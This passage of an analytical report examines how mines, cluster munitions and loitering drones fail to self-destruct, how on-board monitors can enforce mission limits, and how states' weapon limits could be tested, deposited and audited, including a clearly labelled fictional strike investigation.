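The failure rate in the Volcano test depends heavily on how failure is defined. Of the 66 failures, 24 were mines that had never armed, six exploded early and one exploded late. The testers classed only one as a hazardous dud. A programme office that counted only hazardous duds could report one failure in 564, but a clearance team would have to deal with every unexploded mine.

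Failures before arming probably explain much of the gap in Kuwait. A scatterable mine starts its self-destruction timer only after it receives electronic and physical signals at launch. Once it comes to rest, it tests its own circuits. About 0.5% fail this test and destroy themselves at once. In Gator trials, 99% of the mines survived hitting the ground. Of the survivors, 97% of the anti-tank mines and 95% of the anti-personnel mines armed, so roughly 4% to 6% of all the mines ended up broken or unarmed. If the Gator mines dropped in 1991 failed at the same rate, they would have left more than 4,000 duds, even if every armed mine had destroyed itself on time. The protocol's percentages would exclude these duds because they cover only activated mines.

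Ground conditions also affect reliability. The programme office said that testers had set out almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years and that none had stayed live. That is too few mines to establish a failure rate of 6 in a million, even under those conditions. According to Army manuals, mines are less reliable on sand, slopes, snow, vegetation and hard surfaces. Between 5% and 15% of scattered mines come to rest on their edges. In Kuwait, the wind buried some mines and uncovered others.

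CMS employees also described what they believed were Gator duds exploding for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, long after their batteries should have died. They suspected the desert heat was the cause. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the main weakness of self-deactivation, which is that the explosive can outlast the fuze. Bomb-disposal teams therefore waited 22 days, the longest timer setting plus a margin of about 50%, and then normally blew up the remaining mines from a distance.

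Poor records made the timers less useful, since a 48-hour timer is of little help to soldiers who don't know when it started. An Army report found that the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without recording them, and ground units later drove into minefields they did not know about.

### The CBU-105 in Yemen

The CBU-105, the bomb whose 40 small warheads each select their own target, also has fail-safe features. It carries the warheads, called skeets, in ten canisters of four. According to The World (2015), an American public radio programme, the bomb's maker, Textron, programmed the skeets so that one that finds no target can deactivate within eight seconds of launch, explode about 15 metres above the ground, or switch itself off after landing. The designers meant it to leave behind nothing that could explode.

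These features do not exempt the bomb from the cluster munitions convention, because it carries 40 submunitions and the exemption allows at most nine. Neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia has joined the convention, and a Saudi-led coalition used the bomb in Yemen.

A photograph from Saada province in April 2015 shows a canister on the ground with all four skeets still attached. Human Rights Watch later published evidence from other attacks, including a canister with two skeets attached at a cement factory's quarry in Amran in February 2016. It concluded that the skeets had either failed to separate from their canisters or separated without exploding.

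American export law at the time allowed the transfer of cluster munitions only if less than 1% failed. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2016), which campaigns for a ban, argued that the bombs in Yemen did not meet this standard. The photographs prove that the bomb can fail, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many bombs were dropped. Four skeets stuck in one canister would be a 10% failure rate if one bomb was dropped, but 1% if ten were.

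They are better evidence of how the safeguards fail. All three of Textron's outcomes depend on the canister releasing the skeet. A skeet that stays in the canister may never begin the sequence that would destroy it or switch it off. The fault lies outside the skeet, so testing skeets one at a time would miss it.

### American mines in Iran

A weapon that self-destructs as designed can still endanger civilians. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026) reports that four munitions experts identified American BLU-91/B mines, the anti-tank type in the Gator system, in March 2026 images from a village near Shiraz in southern Iran. It also reports that no other party to the war is known to have Gator. The mines lay about five kilometres from an Iranian missile site, so they may have been meant to obstruct mobile launchers. US Central Command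 declined to comment.

An Iranian state news agency reported at least one death, while state television reported several. The BLU-91/B responds to the magnetic disturbance from a large vehicle, but it can also explode when someone moves it. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that its self-destruction setting adds to the danger, because the mine could explode hours or days later beside someone unaware of it. An average Gator minefield measures 650 by 200 metres, enough to cover a good part of a village. A mine with its timer set to 15 days can kill a villager on the third day while working as designed.

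US policy requires landmines to self-destruct but places no express geographic limit on where commanders may use them. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an interim policy in a memo from the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself. It replaced Biden-era rules that had confined anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula. All activated mines, including anti-vehicle mines and those that soldiers place by hand, must self-destruct within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates them. The policy goes further than Amended Protocol II by covering every kind of mine, but it sets no limit of its own on how often these mechanisms may fail. It orders the services to keep checking the reliability of stockpiled mines.

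Senior regional commanders may authorise the mines in major contingencies or "other exceptional circumstances". The interim policy applies until Hegseth signs a permanent one, which he asked officials to recommend within 90 days, by early March 2026. A month after that deadline, Human Rights Watch asked Hegseth in a letter, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), what the current policy was and whether American forces had used Gator in Iran.

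### How a drone should end its mission

Unlike a mine, a drone can move before it becomes harmless. When its time runs out, it can fly to a place where an explosion or a wreck would hurt nobody, if it still has power and can determine its position. The mission file should therefore specify an end state for each way a mission can go wrong. The following defaults apply the reasoning behind the older rules.

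| Event | Default response | Hazard that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Time runs out | Block further attacks, make the warhead safe, fly to a recovery or disposal site | A warhead that did not become safe |
| No target found | The same, without trying a looser profile or a substitute target | The same |
| Link lost when the mission requires approval | Hold fire and follow a fixed route for a few minutes, then end the mission | A crash on the way, if jamming also disrupts navigation |
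| Position lost | Block attacks at once, make the warhead safe, come down | A wreck in an unknown place |
| Damage or power failure | The fuze becomes safe without a command | A wreck that still contains explosive |

The deadline for attacks has to come well before the drone's fuel or battery runs out. If planners let it search until its last minute of flight, it will come down wherever it is. A munition with a range of 100 kilometres may need to stop searching halfway through its flight to return. Flying to a disposal site near the search area would use less fuel or battery power, but someone must make sure the site stays empty.

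Losing the link matters most when a person is supposed to approve each strike or supervise the weapon. The 1907 convention gave drifting mines up to an hour to become harmless after their layer lost control of them. A drone covers much more ground in an hour, so its grace period should be shorter. It should still have one, because otherwise an enemy could end any mission with a few seconds of jamming. During that time, the drone can try to reconnect but should not attack. If a munition is meant to operate without a link from the start, other triggers have to destroy or disable it.

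A drone that fails to find its target is like a torpedo that misses. Kish and colleagues' calculation suggests that loosening the criteria for matching a target near the deadline gains little once false attacks are capped, though a designer may be tempted to let the drone attack something else rather than waste it. A planner can approve a secondary target before launch, but should list it in the mission file with its own limits rather than let the drone choose one because it has found nothing better.

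Self-destruction in the air appeals to armed forces because it denies the enemy a working drone. It may also be the safest choice over open water, but over a town it scatters fragments. The debris of the Molniya that hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia killed three people. An explosion also destroys onboard records that could help investigators. Landing with a neutralized warhead preserves those records, but the ground crew must approach the drone without being certain that the mechanism worked.

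When a drone's propulsion battery runs out, the aircraft comes down, but a separate battery may still power the fuze. If the drone crashes early, even its main battery may have enough charge left to power the fuze for a long time. A safer design would give the fuze a small store of charge that drains within minutes unless working electronics keep refilling it. When the permitted time ends or the electronics fail, the refilling stops and the fuze loses power. The military drawback is that a brief fault could also spoil a legitimate attack.

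A flat battery would not make every warhead safe. Some rocket-propelled grenades, which soldiers often attach to small drones, have piezoelectric fuzes. These contain a crystal that generates a current when struck, so they can fire without a battery. Such a warhead needs a physical barrier or a switch that breaks the firing circuit by default.

Experience in Kuwait and Yemen suggests that designers should measure failures among all drones launched, including damaged ones. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones. Of these, 600 attack and explode, 300 find no target, and jamming or gunfire brings down 100. If self-destruction fails in 2% of the undamaged drones and half of the damaged ones, 6 + 50 = 56 unexploded warheads remain. A test of undamaged drones would give a failure rate of 2%, but the rate among the 400 drones that needed to self-destruct would be 14%.

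If the fuze's power then ran out as planned in 99% of those 56 drones, on average fewer than one could still fire as designed. But clearance teams would have to find all 56 explosive charges. The six undamaged drones should be at or near the disposal site. The other 50 could be anywhere along their routes, and without a link the army may not know which drones they were.

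## How limits are enforced on board

A deadline or boundary in a mission file has no effect unless something on board can enforce it even when the weapon's main software fails. In August 2010 a US Navy MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and strayed into the protected airspace around Washington. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues at NASA, cites the incident to show why a drone needs its own means of staying inside its permitted area. NASA has built and tested such a system for civil drones. Much of the reasoning behind it also applies to weapons, but a warhead complicates it.

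### A simple monitor for complex software

Aviation authorities normally approve software based on evidence gathered before flight that it will behave correctly. This evidence is hard to produce for a program that uses machine learning, or for a bought-in component whose source code the aircraft maker cannot see. Run-time assurance is an alternative. Engineers add a much simpler program that monitors the aircraft in flight and takes over if the complex one is about to make it breach a limit. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, quotes the computer scientist Lui Sha's phrase for this, "using simplicity to control complexity". The engineers then concentrate on showing that the simple program works.

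ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, is a civil standard for keeping the behavior of uncrewed aircraft within safe limits. The complex part of a system, whose behavior is being limited, can also be a person. On American F-16 fighters, an automatic system monitors the pilot's flying, takes control if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and returns control once the aircraft is clear.

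Rocket launches use a similar principle. In *Autonomous Flight Safety System*, Simpson describes an on-board system that uses rules set by range safety officials to decide whether to destroy a rocket in flight. According to *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles*, such systems are gradually replacing the ground personnel who used to make that decision. A NASA bulletin distinguishes the core software from a "mission data load", which resembles a weapon's mission file. Range safety officials trust pre-launch rules to stop a flight, which is a narrower task than choosing what to attack.

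### One cycle of checks

F3269 has four trusted parts: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. In a loitering munition that has found a possible target, one cycle might run as follows:

1. The targeting software sends a request to attack, with the object's position and class.
2. The input manager rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and checks whether readings from different sensors agree.
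3. The safety monitor compares the mission file with the time since launch, the number of attacks so far, the positions of the munition and the object, and the reported class.
4. If every comparison passes, the switch lets the attack proceed. If any comparison fails or a reading is missing, the switch blocks the attack and passes control to the recovery function, which might fly the munition to a disposal site.
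5. A fraction of a second later the cycle repeats, and the permission lapses unless the monitor renews it.

The monitor has to act before a breach. ASTM therefore requires a hard bound and, inside it, a threshold that triggers the recovery. If the aircraft crosses the hard bound, the whole system has failed. A diving munition eventually reaches a point where it can no longer pull out, so the monitor must block any dive that would end after the deadline, even one that would begin before it.

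The standard also allows an aircraft to operate only in conditions where the monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. This rule would be harder for weapons to meet, because a small civil drone can often come down in an empty field, but a munition over a town may have nowhere to land without putting an explosive near people.

### What NASA tested

Many civil drones already have a geofence, which keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area or outside a forbidden one. It usually shares the autopilot's processor and sensors, so a single fault can disable both. NASA's Safeguard is a separate box with its own power supply and positioning equipment. Dill, Young and Hayhurst, in *SAFEGUARD*, explain that the device starts in a state of "violation" and prevents take-off until it has evidence that the drone complies with every limit.

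The operator loads the corners of one permitted area and any forbidden zones, which then stay fixed for the whole flight. As the drone nears a boundary, Safeguard warns the autopilot. If the autopilot does not turn the drone away in time, Safeguard ends the flight, for instance by cutting power to the motors.

Because the program is small, NASA could check it unusually thoroughly. Dill and colleagues report mathematical proofs for many of the functions that determine whether a point lies inside a polygon. The proofs assume infinitely precise numbers, but a computer rounds them, so the team also tested the code on 500 polygons with 200 points each. They checked that any point where the code's result differed from the proven one lay very close to an edge. This is strong evidence that the geometry is right, but it doesn't show that the position fed into the program is correct.

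In a second *SAFEGUARD* paper, Young, Dill and colleagues describe a series of flights that repeatedly crossed a boundary, during which Safeguard had no false alarms or missed detections. In another test, they simulated a failed autopilot that did not respond to the warning and flew on towards a forbidden zone. Safeguard triggered a landing before the drone reached the zone.

*Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) covers 48 flights, two of which ended when a small explosive cutter severed the motors' power cable. The team had planned to fly the first of these drones at the boundary, but it malfunctioned before they could. It surged upwards when the operator switched to automatic flight, then began an emergency descent without holding its position and drifted on the wind towards the boundary. Safeguard cut the power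 while a safety pilot was trying to regain control. The second drone flew at the boundary as planned. Both drones came down inside the boundary.

The first case is more persuasive, because Safeguard handled a real fault that nobody had scripted. But the sample is small. The termination signal worked ten times in all, counting eight earlier flights in which it lit a lamp or cut a dummy wire. A mechanism that failed one time in ten would still have about a 35% chance of passing ten tests. Both drones were also multirotors flying in light winds, with no enemy trying to interfere.

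The cutter needs an electric current to fire, so if its supply failed, the drone would keep flying. The engineers considered heavy-duty relays instead, but found them large, heavy and likely to overheat. Blocking an attack is easier than stopping an aircraft, because the weapon's firing circuit can stay open unless the monitor closes it.

### Which limits a monitor can check

A monitor can check a limit reliably if it can measure the relevant quantity itself.

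| Limit | What the monitor uses | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Its own clock, started at launch | Slight drift, or a restart |
| Number of attacks | Its own count of permissions | A fault that fires the weapon without permission |
| Area | Estimates of position | Jamming, false signals or sensor drift |
| Target class | A label from the recognition software | A wrong label |

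A time limit is the easiest to enforce, because a quartz clock that drifts by 50 parts per million is wrong by only about one second after six hours. If the power fails and the clock restarts, the monitor should treat the permitted time as over. A limit on the number of attacks is nearly as easy, provided that the monitor adds one to the count before it permits each attack. If the system crashes between those two steps, the weapon loses one permitted attack instead of gaining an extra one.

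Position is harder to measure reliably. In the NASA tests, moving the satellite antennas from a lower tray to the drone's upper deck greatly reduced the error. Buildings can block or reflect the signals, and an enemy can jam them. Comparing two satellite receivers helps if one breaks, but jamming can affect both. Young and colleagues used a network of small ground transmitters as an independent source of position data. An attacker can seldom install such a network in enemy territory, so a munition would need other aids, such as inertial sensors that track its movements or a camera whose view of the ground is compared with stored images.

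The limit on target class is the least reliable to enforce. The monitor can confirm that the recognition software reported "tank" with a high enough score, and that tanks are on the day's list. It cannot confirm that the object is a tank without recognising it independently, which would require a second complex program. Simple plausibility checks can catch some errors, such as a "tank" moving at 150 kilometres per hour or a "warship" on dry land, but they would not catch a tractor mistaken for a tank.

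A monitor enforces whatever limits someone has loaded, even if they are wrong. If a planner enters a hospital's coordinates incorrectly, the monitor excludes the wrong building. NASA's team borrowed the airline industry's standards for map data, which cover accuracy, timeliness and a traceable record of changes. Dill and colleagues point out that even with correct data, Safeguard gives no assurance that the drone will carry out its mission properly inside the boundary; a weapon with such a monitor could still attack the wrong target there.

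### The margin at a boundary

An aircraft cannot stop at once, and its measured position is never exact. The monitor must therefore act some distance inside the boundary:

margin = position error + distance flown while the monitor reacts + distance travelled after it acts

The example below uses NASA's figures for a drone flying at 5 metres per second at a height of 30 metres, with a 15-knot tailwind. The position error is an assumption.

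| Part of the margin | Distance |
|---|---|
| Position error | 3.0 m |
| Flight during a reaction time of 0.55 seconds | 2.8 m |
| Fall after the power cut, ignoring wind and drag | 12.4 m |
| Extra drift in the wind | 8.6 m |
| Total | 26.8 m |

The monitor has to cut the power about 27 metres before the boundary. In a permitted area 100 metres square, that leaves a square 46 metres wide, or about a fifth of the area. A forbidden zone needs the same margin around its outside.

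The wind figure comes from only two falls, in which Geuther and colleagues found that the drones travelled about 6 and 3 metres further than a calculation without wind or drag predicted. In the first flight, the team had tried to allow for such effects through Safeguard's acceleration settings, but the horizontal setting was half what it needed to be to match the fall. They later chose a separate 10-metre buffer.

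A faster aircraft needs much more room. At 100 kilometres per hour and the same height, it would travel about 84 metres during the reaction and the fall alone, ignoring drag. A winged drone can also glide a long way without power, so Dill and colleagues suggest forcing its control surfaces into positions that bring it down quickly. A munition needs a further allowance for blast and fragments, because the boundary is supposed to protect people outside it. A monitor that permits or blocks attacks must also allow for error in the target's estimated position.

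### Losing position

When a weapon loses satellite signals, its inertial sensors can usually still estimate its position, but the error grows over time. The margin must grow with the error, which shrinks the area where the monitor can permit an attack. A munition ten kilometres inside its boundary over open sea could continue for some time, while one searching 200 metres from a clinic might have to stop almost immediately.

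The monitor should block attacks when the position error leaves no permitted area, or when the position sources disagree by more than a set amount. Safeguard is stricter and ends the flight if either of its two satellite-based sources fails or the two diverge too far. Ending the flight suits a light drone over an empty field. Safeguard's design is based on the premise that losing an uncrewed aircraft is not in itself a safety catastrophe, which is not true when the aircraft carries a warhead.

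A munition should block attacks and make its warhead safe before it comes down. If the signals return quickly and the sources agree for a set period, the monitor could lift the block, unless the warhead has already permanently neutralized itself.

This rule has a serious military drawback, because jamming would stop attacks even by weapons that need no operator. But a munition that keeps attacking without a usable position no longer has an area limit, only its deadline, any cap on attacks and its target profile. Armed forces that want weapons to work under jamming need navigation that does not depend on satellites and whose error they have measured.

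### Learning and new software

One purpose of run-time assurance is to permit software that changes. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an autopilot that keeps learning in flight while a fixed monitor stops unsafe manoeuvres and a human pilot serves as a second backup. A munition's flight control could learn in the same way without weakening the munition's limits on area and time, because the monitor measures both independently of the flight control.

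The monitor takes the target class from the recognition software, so it would not detect a change in classification if that software kept learning after launch. Designers should therefore freeze both the recognition software and the monitor's rules before launch.

A revision made between missions can be tested before use. F3269 is meant to let makers upgrade the complex part after certification without repeating much of the approval. For a weapon, this would make sense for a new route planner. A new image classifier needs fresh trials, because it may make different mistakes, causing the weapon to attack the wrong objects while staying within every limit the monitor can measure. A heavier or faster munition also needs a larger margin, even if its software is identical.

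The owner can also replace the monitor, so although a monitor can restrain faulty software, it cannot by itself restrain the state that owns the weapon. A civil operator usually wants the geofence to work, but an armed force that is losing a war may not. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider AI chips that would enforce agreed rules on drones, an idea they call "quite speculative". Two of the problems they leave open are how to turn arms control commitments into rules that a chip can check, and how to stop a state from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one in wartime.

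### Locked limits and the power to cancel

Safeguard has no provision for changing its boundaries in flight, and its designers isolated its outputs so that no signal could enter through them. A weapon built this way would not accept a false order to widen its area, but nobody could call it off, even if a bus carrying civilians drove into the area a minute after launch.

One compromise is a monitor that accepts only messages that tighten the limits, the simplest being an order to cancel the mission. The monitor could use simple comparisons to check that the new area lies wholly inside the old one, the deadline is no later, the cap is no higher, and the list of target profiles contains nothing new. A cryptographic signature would show that the message came from someone with the right key.

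Shrinking the area can still raise the risk if the search time stays the same, as in the earlier village example. The monitor could prevent this by shortening the remaining search time in proportion to the area.

Any channel for changing the limits after launch adds a receiver that can fail, and it works only while the link does. The signed and deposited mission file also no longer shows which limits applied, unless the weapon records every change. The Geneva negotiators deleted a draft clause on mission parameters, so for now these choices are mainly up to designers and their governments.

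Commanders would also lose some flexibility. If an enemy column moved just beyond the boundary, they could not extend the area and would have to launch another munition with a new mission file.

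## How the limits can be audited

An on-board monitor can keep a weapon within the limits in its mission file, but the armed force that owns the weapon also controls the monitor and writes the file, so someone else has to check both. Auditors have to answer three questions about pre-launch limits, each of which needs different evidence.

| Question | Who could check | Evidence | What would remain unknown |
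|---|---|---|---|
| Can this type of weapon respect its limits? | The state's own testers and legal reviewers, sometimes an ally or a buyer | Trial results, the monitor's code, the software version tested | Behaviour in untested conditions or after an update |
| What limits did people set for this mission? | A military inspectorate or court, or a treaty body if states create one | The signed mission file and a hash deposited before launch | Whether the weapon flew with that file |
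| Did the weapon keep to them? | Investigators, including outsiders who can reach the site | The on-board log, wreckage, place and time of impact | Why the weapon chose the object, if the log is lost |

A good answer to one question is little evidence of good answers to the others. A munition may be thoroughly tested but carry a file that lets it search a whole city, or it may drift out of its area even though its file was carefully written.

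### Reviewing a type of weapon

The weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is the closest thing in existing law to an audit of a weapon type. However, the state reviews its own weapon and doesn't have to publish the result. The state must determine whether the law would forbid using the weapon in some or all circumstances, which doesn't necessarily involve testing whether a boundary holds under jamming.

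In the last week of the Geneva talks, Ukraine's delegate said that some parties to the protocol lack review procedures, while some states outside it have effective ones, according to the United Nations transcript. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a state has reviewed a given weapon just because it is a party to the protocol. Britain saw particular value in states voluntarily sharing how they review weapons. Such exchanges would reveal a state's procedures, but not its findings about any particular weapon.

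A review also covers only the version that the reviewers examined. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes legal controls built into AI systems, lists this problem among the risks for armed forces. It suggests registering the state of the AI model and tying the legal review to it. For a weapon, reviewers could compute a hash of the monitor and the recognition software, and every mission file could cite that hash. An auditor could then check whether the software had changed since the review. States in Geneva disagreed about whether a "substantial" or a "material" change should trigger a new review. A hash can't settle that, because even correcting a spelling mistake in the code changes it.

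Testers should try to break the limits. They can cut the power, feed the receiver false positions or corrupt the mission file, then see whether the limits still block attacks. They can run thousands of such trials on a time limit at a workbench. Testing a limit on target class requires flights or recorded scenes with many kinds of vehicle, which take longer and cost more.

### How many clean trials are enough

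Suppose a weapon fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total, and if two fail, about 6,300.

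By this rule, the test of almost 67,000 American mines on a proving ground, all of which went dead, gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 45 in a million. Establishing the Pentagon's figure of 6 in a million would have required testing about 500,000 mines without a failure.

These bounds hold only for the conditions tested. If testers spread 3,000 clean trials evenly over ten kinds of terrain and weather, they show a rate below 1 in 1,000 for that mixture. For any single condition, such as fresh snow, they have only 300 trials and a bound of 1 in 100. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of the ten would take 30,000 clean trials. In Geneva, Utrecht University's delegate objected to deleting the word "variable" from a draft clause on test environments, because the shorter text would allow tests in a narrow range of settings unlike those of actual use.

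Encounters on the same flight are also not fully independent, because they share the same light, weather and sensor. A common correction divides the number of encounters by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number per flight and r is the correlation between their outcomes. If a munition sees 50 civilian vehicles on each of 60 flights and r is 0.1, the 3,000 encounters are equivalent to about 510 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 170. Simulations can supply millions more trials, but the resulting bound applies to the simulator, and someone must show that the simulator resembles the battlefield.

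Selective reporting can invalidate the statistics. A weapon that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. If the maker repeats the series 20 times, the chance that at least one series has no failures is 64%. Auditors therefore need a list of all planned trials, which the maker should file before starting. The test is also hard for honest makers to pass, because a weapon has a 90% chance of passing only if it fails no more than about once in 28,000 trials.

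### Depositing the mission file

Gubrud and Altmann designed their sealed records for human approvals, which a state can record only as an attack happens. A mission file exists before launch, so a state can commit itself to the limits before anyone knows how the mission will turn out. An adapted scheme could work like this:

1. The planner completes the mission file, including the weapon's serial number and the hash of the reviewed software.
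2. A computer adds a long random number to the file and computes a hash of the whole.
3. The approving officer signs the hash digitally. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.
4. The state sends the signed hash to a depositary, which returns a receipt with the time. This could be a military inspectorate or a treaty body. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold hashes even before states agree on a treaty.
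5. The weapon accepts the file only with a valid signature and receipt, and it writes the file's hash into its log.
6. After an incident, the state hands over the file with its random number, and the auditor recomputes the hash.

The random number is necessary because a mission file, unlike a video, is short and predictable. Suppose an enemy can guess everything except the search area and the times. If the area is a rectangle on a one-kilometre grid within a region 100 kilometres square, and the search starts and ends on a quarter-hour, there are fewer than 120 billion possibilities. A computer that tries a billion hashes per second would find the right one within two minutes, perhaps before the munition arrived. With a secret 256-bit random number included, there are far too many possibilities to try.

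A sudden batch of deposits, such as 500 new hashes at dawn, could also give away an attack. A state could instead combine a day's files in a hash tree. It hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, and deposits only that one. To prove later that a file was among 1,000, it reveals the file and about ten other hashes. However, a mission planned after the daily deposit needs a separate one.

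A dishonest state might deposit two files for the same munition, one with narrow limits and one with wide limits, and later produce whichever fitted the result. To prevent this, the rules would have to allow only one valid file per serial number at a time and give each serial number a fixed place in the tree.

Blycha and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a fictional search-and-rescue drone. The planner pairs each paragraph of an ordinary operation order with a rule that a computer can test. A chip in the drone blocks manoeuvres outside the rules, with or without a radio link, and sends back its records when the link is restored. The proposal is still a concept. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal weapons to a later paper and list practical testing among the open questions.

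### Logs and wreckage

The log should include every check the weapon's monitor made, with the time, estimated position, reported target class and result, so that an auditor can tell whether the weapon kept to its limits. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems in general, describes how to make later changes to such a log detectable. Each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. If the checks follow fixed rules, an auditor can also rerun them on the recorded inputs and see whether the results agree. This works well for a monitor that compares a few numbers, but to repeat the classification of a target, the auditor would also need the sensor images.

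A state that holds the only copy of the log can still change an entry and recompute the hashes that follow, or delete the most recent entries. To detect this, an outside party must hold a recent hash of the log. A hash is only 32 bytes long, so a munition could transmit one every few minutes, but any transmission might reveal the munition's position. If a munition transmits nothing and explodes on its target, the log survives only if it is stored in a protected memory chip, which adds weight and cost.

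Investigators can fill some of the gaps by examining wreckage. Kallenborn notes that they have recovered flight logs, altitude data, images and video from drones, and that organisations such as Conflict Armament Research trace components to their origin. Investigators may have reference data on the standard software and parts of commercial drones, but they usually lack it for military models.

The site of a strike is often better evidence than the wreckage. Investigators can record the crater's coordinates, and a phone video may show when the explosion happened. Once the state has given them access to the mission file, they can compare the location and time with the boundary and deadline it contains, even if the log is gone. They can't check real-time approval this way, because a crater doesn't show whether anyone approved the strike.

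### A fictional strike, from deposit to finding

The following incident is invented. At 04:10 an army deposits the hash of a mission file for munition 417. The file allows one attack on a tracked armoured vehicle, between 05:20 and 06:20, inside an eight-by-five-kilometre rectangle. The recognition software must give the target a score of at least 0.90. The army launches the munition at 05:00. At 06:05 an explosion 240 metres outside the rectangle's eastern boundary destroys a bulldozer and kills two road workers.

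A treaty body investigates the strike. A motor fragment carries the serial number 417, and a worker's phone video confirms the time. The army hands over the file and its random number, and their hash matches the one it deposited. The match shows that the army had set these limits by 04:10 and did not invent them afterwards. The investigators can also conclude, without any log, that the munition broke its area limit and hit something outside its permitted class.

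They then find the munition's memory chip. According to the log, the munition had loaded the deposited file. It lost satellite signals at 05:41 and estimated its position from inertial sensors for the next 24 minutes. At the moment of attack, it calculated that the bulldozer was 180 metres inside the boundary and that its own position error was at most 150 metres. The monitor therefore permitted the attack. When the investigators run the logged values through the monitor's code, they get the same result. But the bulldozer was 240 metres outside the boundary, so the real error was at least 420 metres.

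The army's test records show why nobody had noticed the problem. Testers had never jammed the satellite signals for more than ten minutes, and their vehicle trials had included farm tractors but no tracked construction machines like the bulldozer, which the software gave a score of 0.93.

The investigators find that the monitor applied its rules correctly but relied on an estimate of position error that was far too low, and that the recognition software misclassified the bulldozer. Both faults were present in every munition of that type. They recommend that the army block attacks once a munition has gone ten minutes without satellite signals, and stop using the target profile near roadworks until it has run new trials.

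The file does not show whether the planner knew about the roadworks. The chip recorded the software version that the munition reported, but this does not prove that the munition was running that version. If the chip had been destroyed, the investigators could not have told whether the navigation had failed or someone had secretly widened the limits in the file.

### When the owner swaps the software

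Altmann objects to inspecting software because the owner could load a different version afterwards, and the same objection applies to pre-launch limits. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, point out that a state could change its software quickly and in large numbers, far more easily than it could build more missiles. A state could also deposit a mission file with narrow limits and load one with wide limits, and the deposited hash would still match the narrow file.

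But a munition with a secretly widened file may strike outside the declared limits, where people can see the result. Suppose a state launches 200 such munitions, each with a one in ten chance of striking outside its declared area or time, and outsiders can locate and attribute one in five of those strikes. Each munition has a 2% chance of exposing the fraud, so a single one will almost certainly go undetected. If the cases are independent, the chance that all 200 go undetected is only about 2%. Deposits are therefore much better at revealing repeated cheating than a single instance.

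This reasoning fails for limits that outsiders can't observe. If a state secretly lowered the minimum score for a match from 0.90 to 0.60, the weapon would hit more civilian vehicles inside the declared area. Each strike would look like an ordinary recognition error, and only an unusually high number would raise suspicion.

A state could also launch weapons without depositing anything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared activities from showing that there are no undeclared ones. The paper is about large data centres, but the distinction matters for munitions too. A treaty could treat any strike without a matching deposit as a violation, so that investigators would not have to prove what limits the weapon carried. They would still have to prove whose weapon it was, which is hard when both sides fly similar drones built from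 commercial parts.

### Limits that rest on hardware

Some limits depend partly on physical features that an inspector can measure. The table lists the limits from most dependent on hardware to most dependent on code.

| Limit | Physical feature | What still depends on code | How to evade the physical feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | A single warhead or a small magazine | Any cap below the magazine's capacity | Reload, or launch more weapons |
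| Time in the air | Fuel tank or battery | When the search starts and ends | Fit a larger tank or battery |
| Area | Range from the launch site | The boundary and excluded zones | Extend the range or move the launcher |
| Target class | Type of sensor | The signal library or image model, and the required score | Add another sensor |

A drone's battery can physically limit how far it flies and how much area it searches. Suppose a drone uses 250 watts in level flight at 100 kilometres per hour. A 500 watt-hour battery keeps it in the air for two hours, and a 125 watt-hour battery for half an hour. With the smaller battery, it can fly no more than 50 kilometres and, at the search rate used earlier, search at most 25 square kilometres, and no software update can change those limits. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the batteries would weigh 2.5 and about 0.6 kilograms, so an inspector could tell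 them apart with a kitchen scale.

Sensor type is weaker evidence of a munition's limits. A munition whose only sensor is a radar-signal receiver can't recognise a person on foot, whatever its software. But small cameras are cheap, and a technician could add one in an afternoon.

For this reason, Scharre and Lamberth recommend considering limits on size, weight, endurance and payload. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile, although states were worried about the nuclear warheads the missiles might carry. An article in Communications of the ACM adds that agreements can restrict where a state may station its missiles. A similar rule could keep short-range munitions so far from a border that they could not reach the other side unless they were visibly moved first.

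Physical limits have the drawback of also restricting weapons that a person controls throughout. Scharre and Lamberth's example, a ban on all small armed drones, probably comes too late, like the wider ban that Altmann considered, because Russia and Ukraine have already built and fielded such drones by the million. A small battery also imposes the same limit on every mission, so it would prevent a commander from searching empty sea for two hours, even though the risk to civilians there might be tiny.

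### Audits within a state and between rivals

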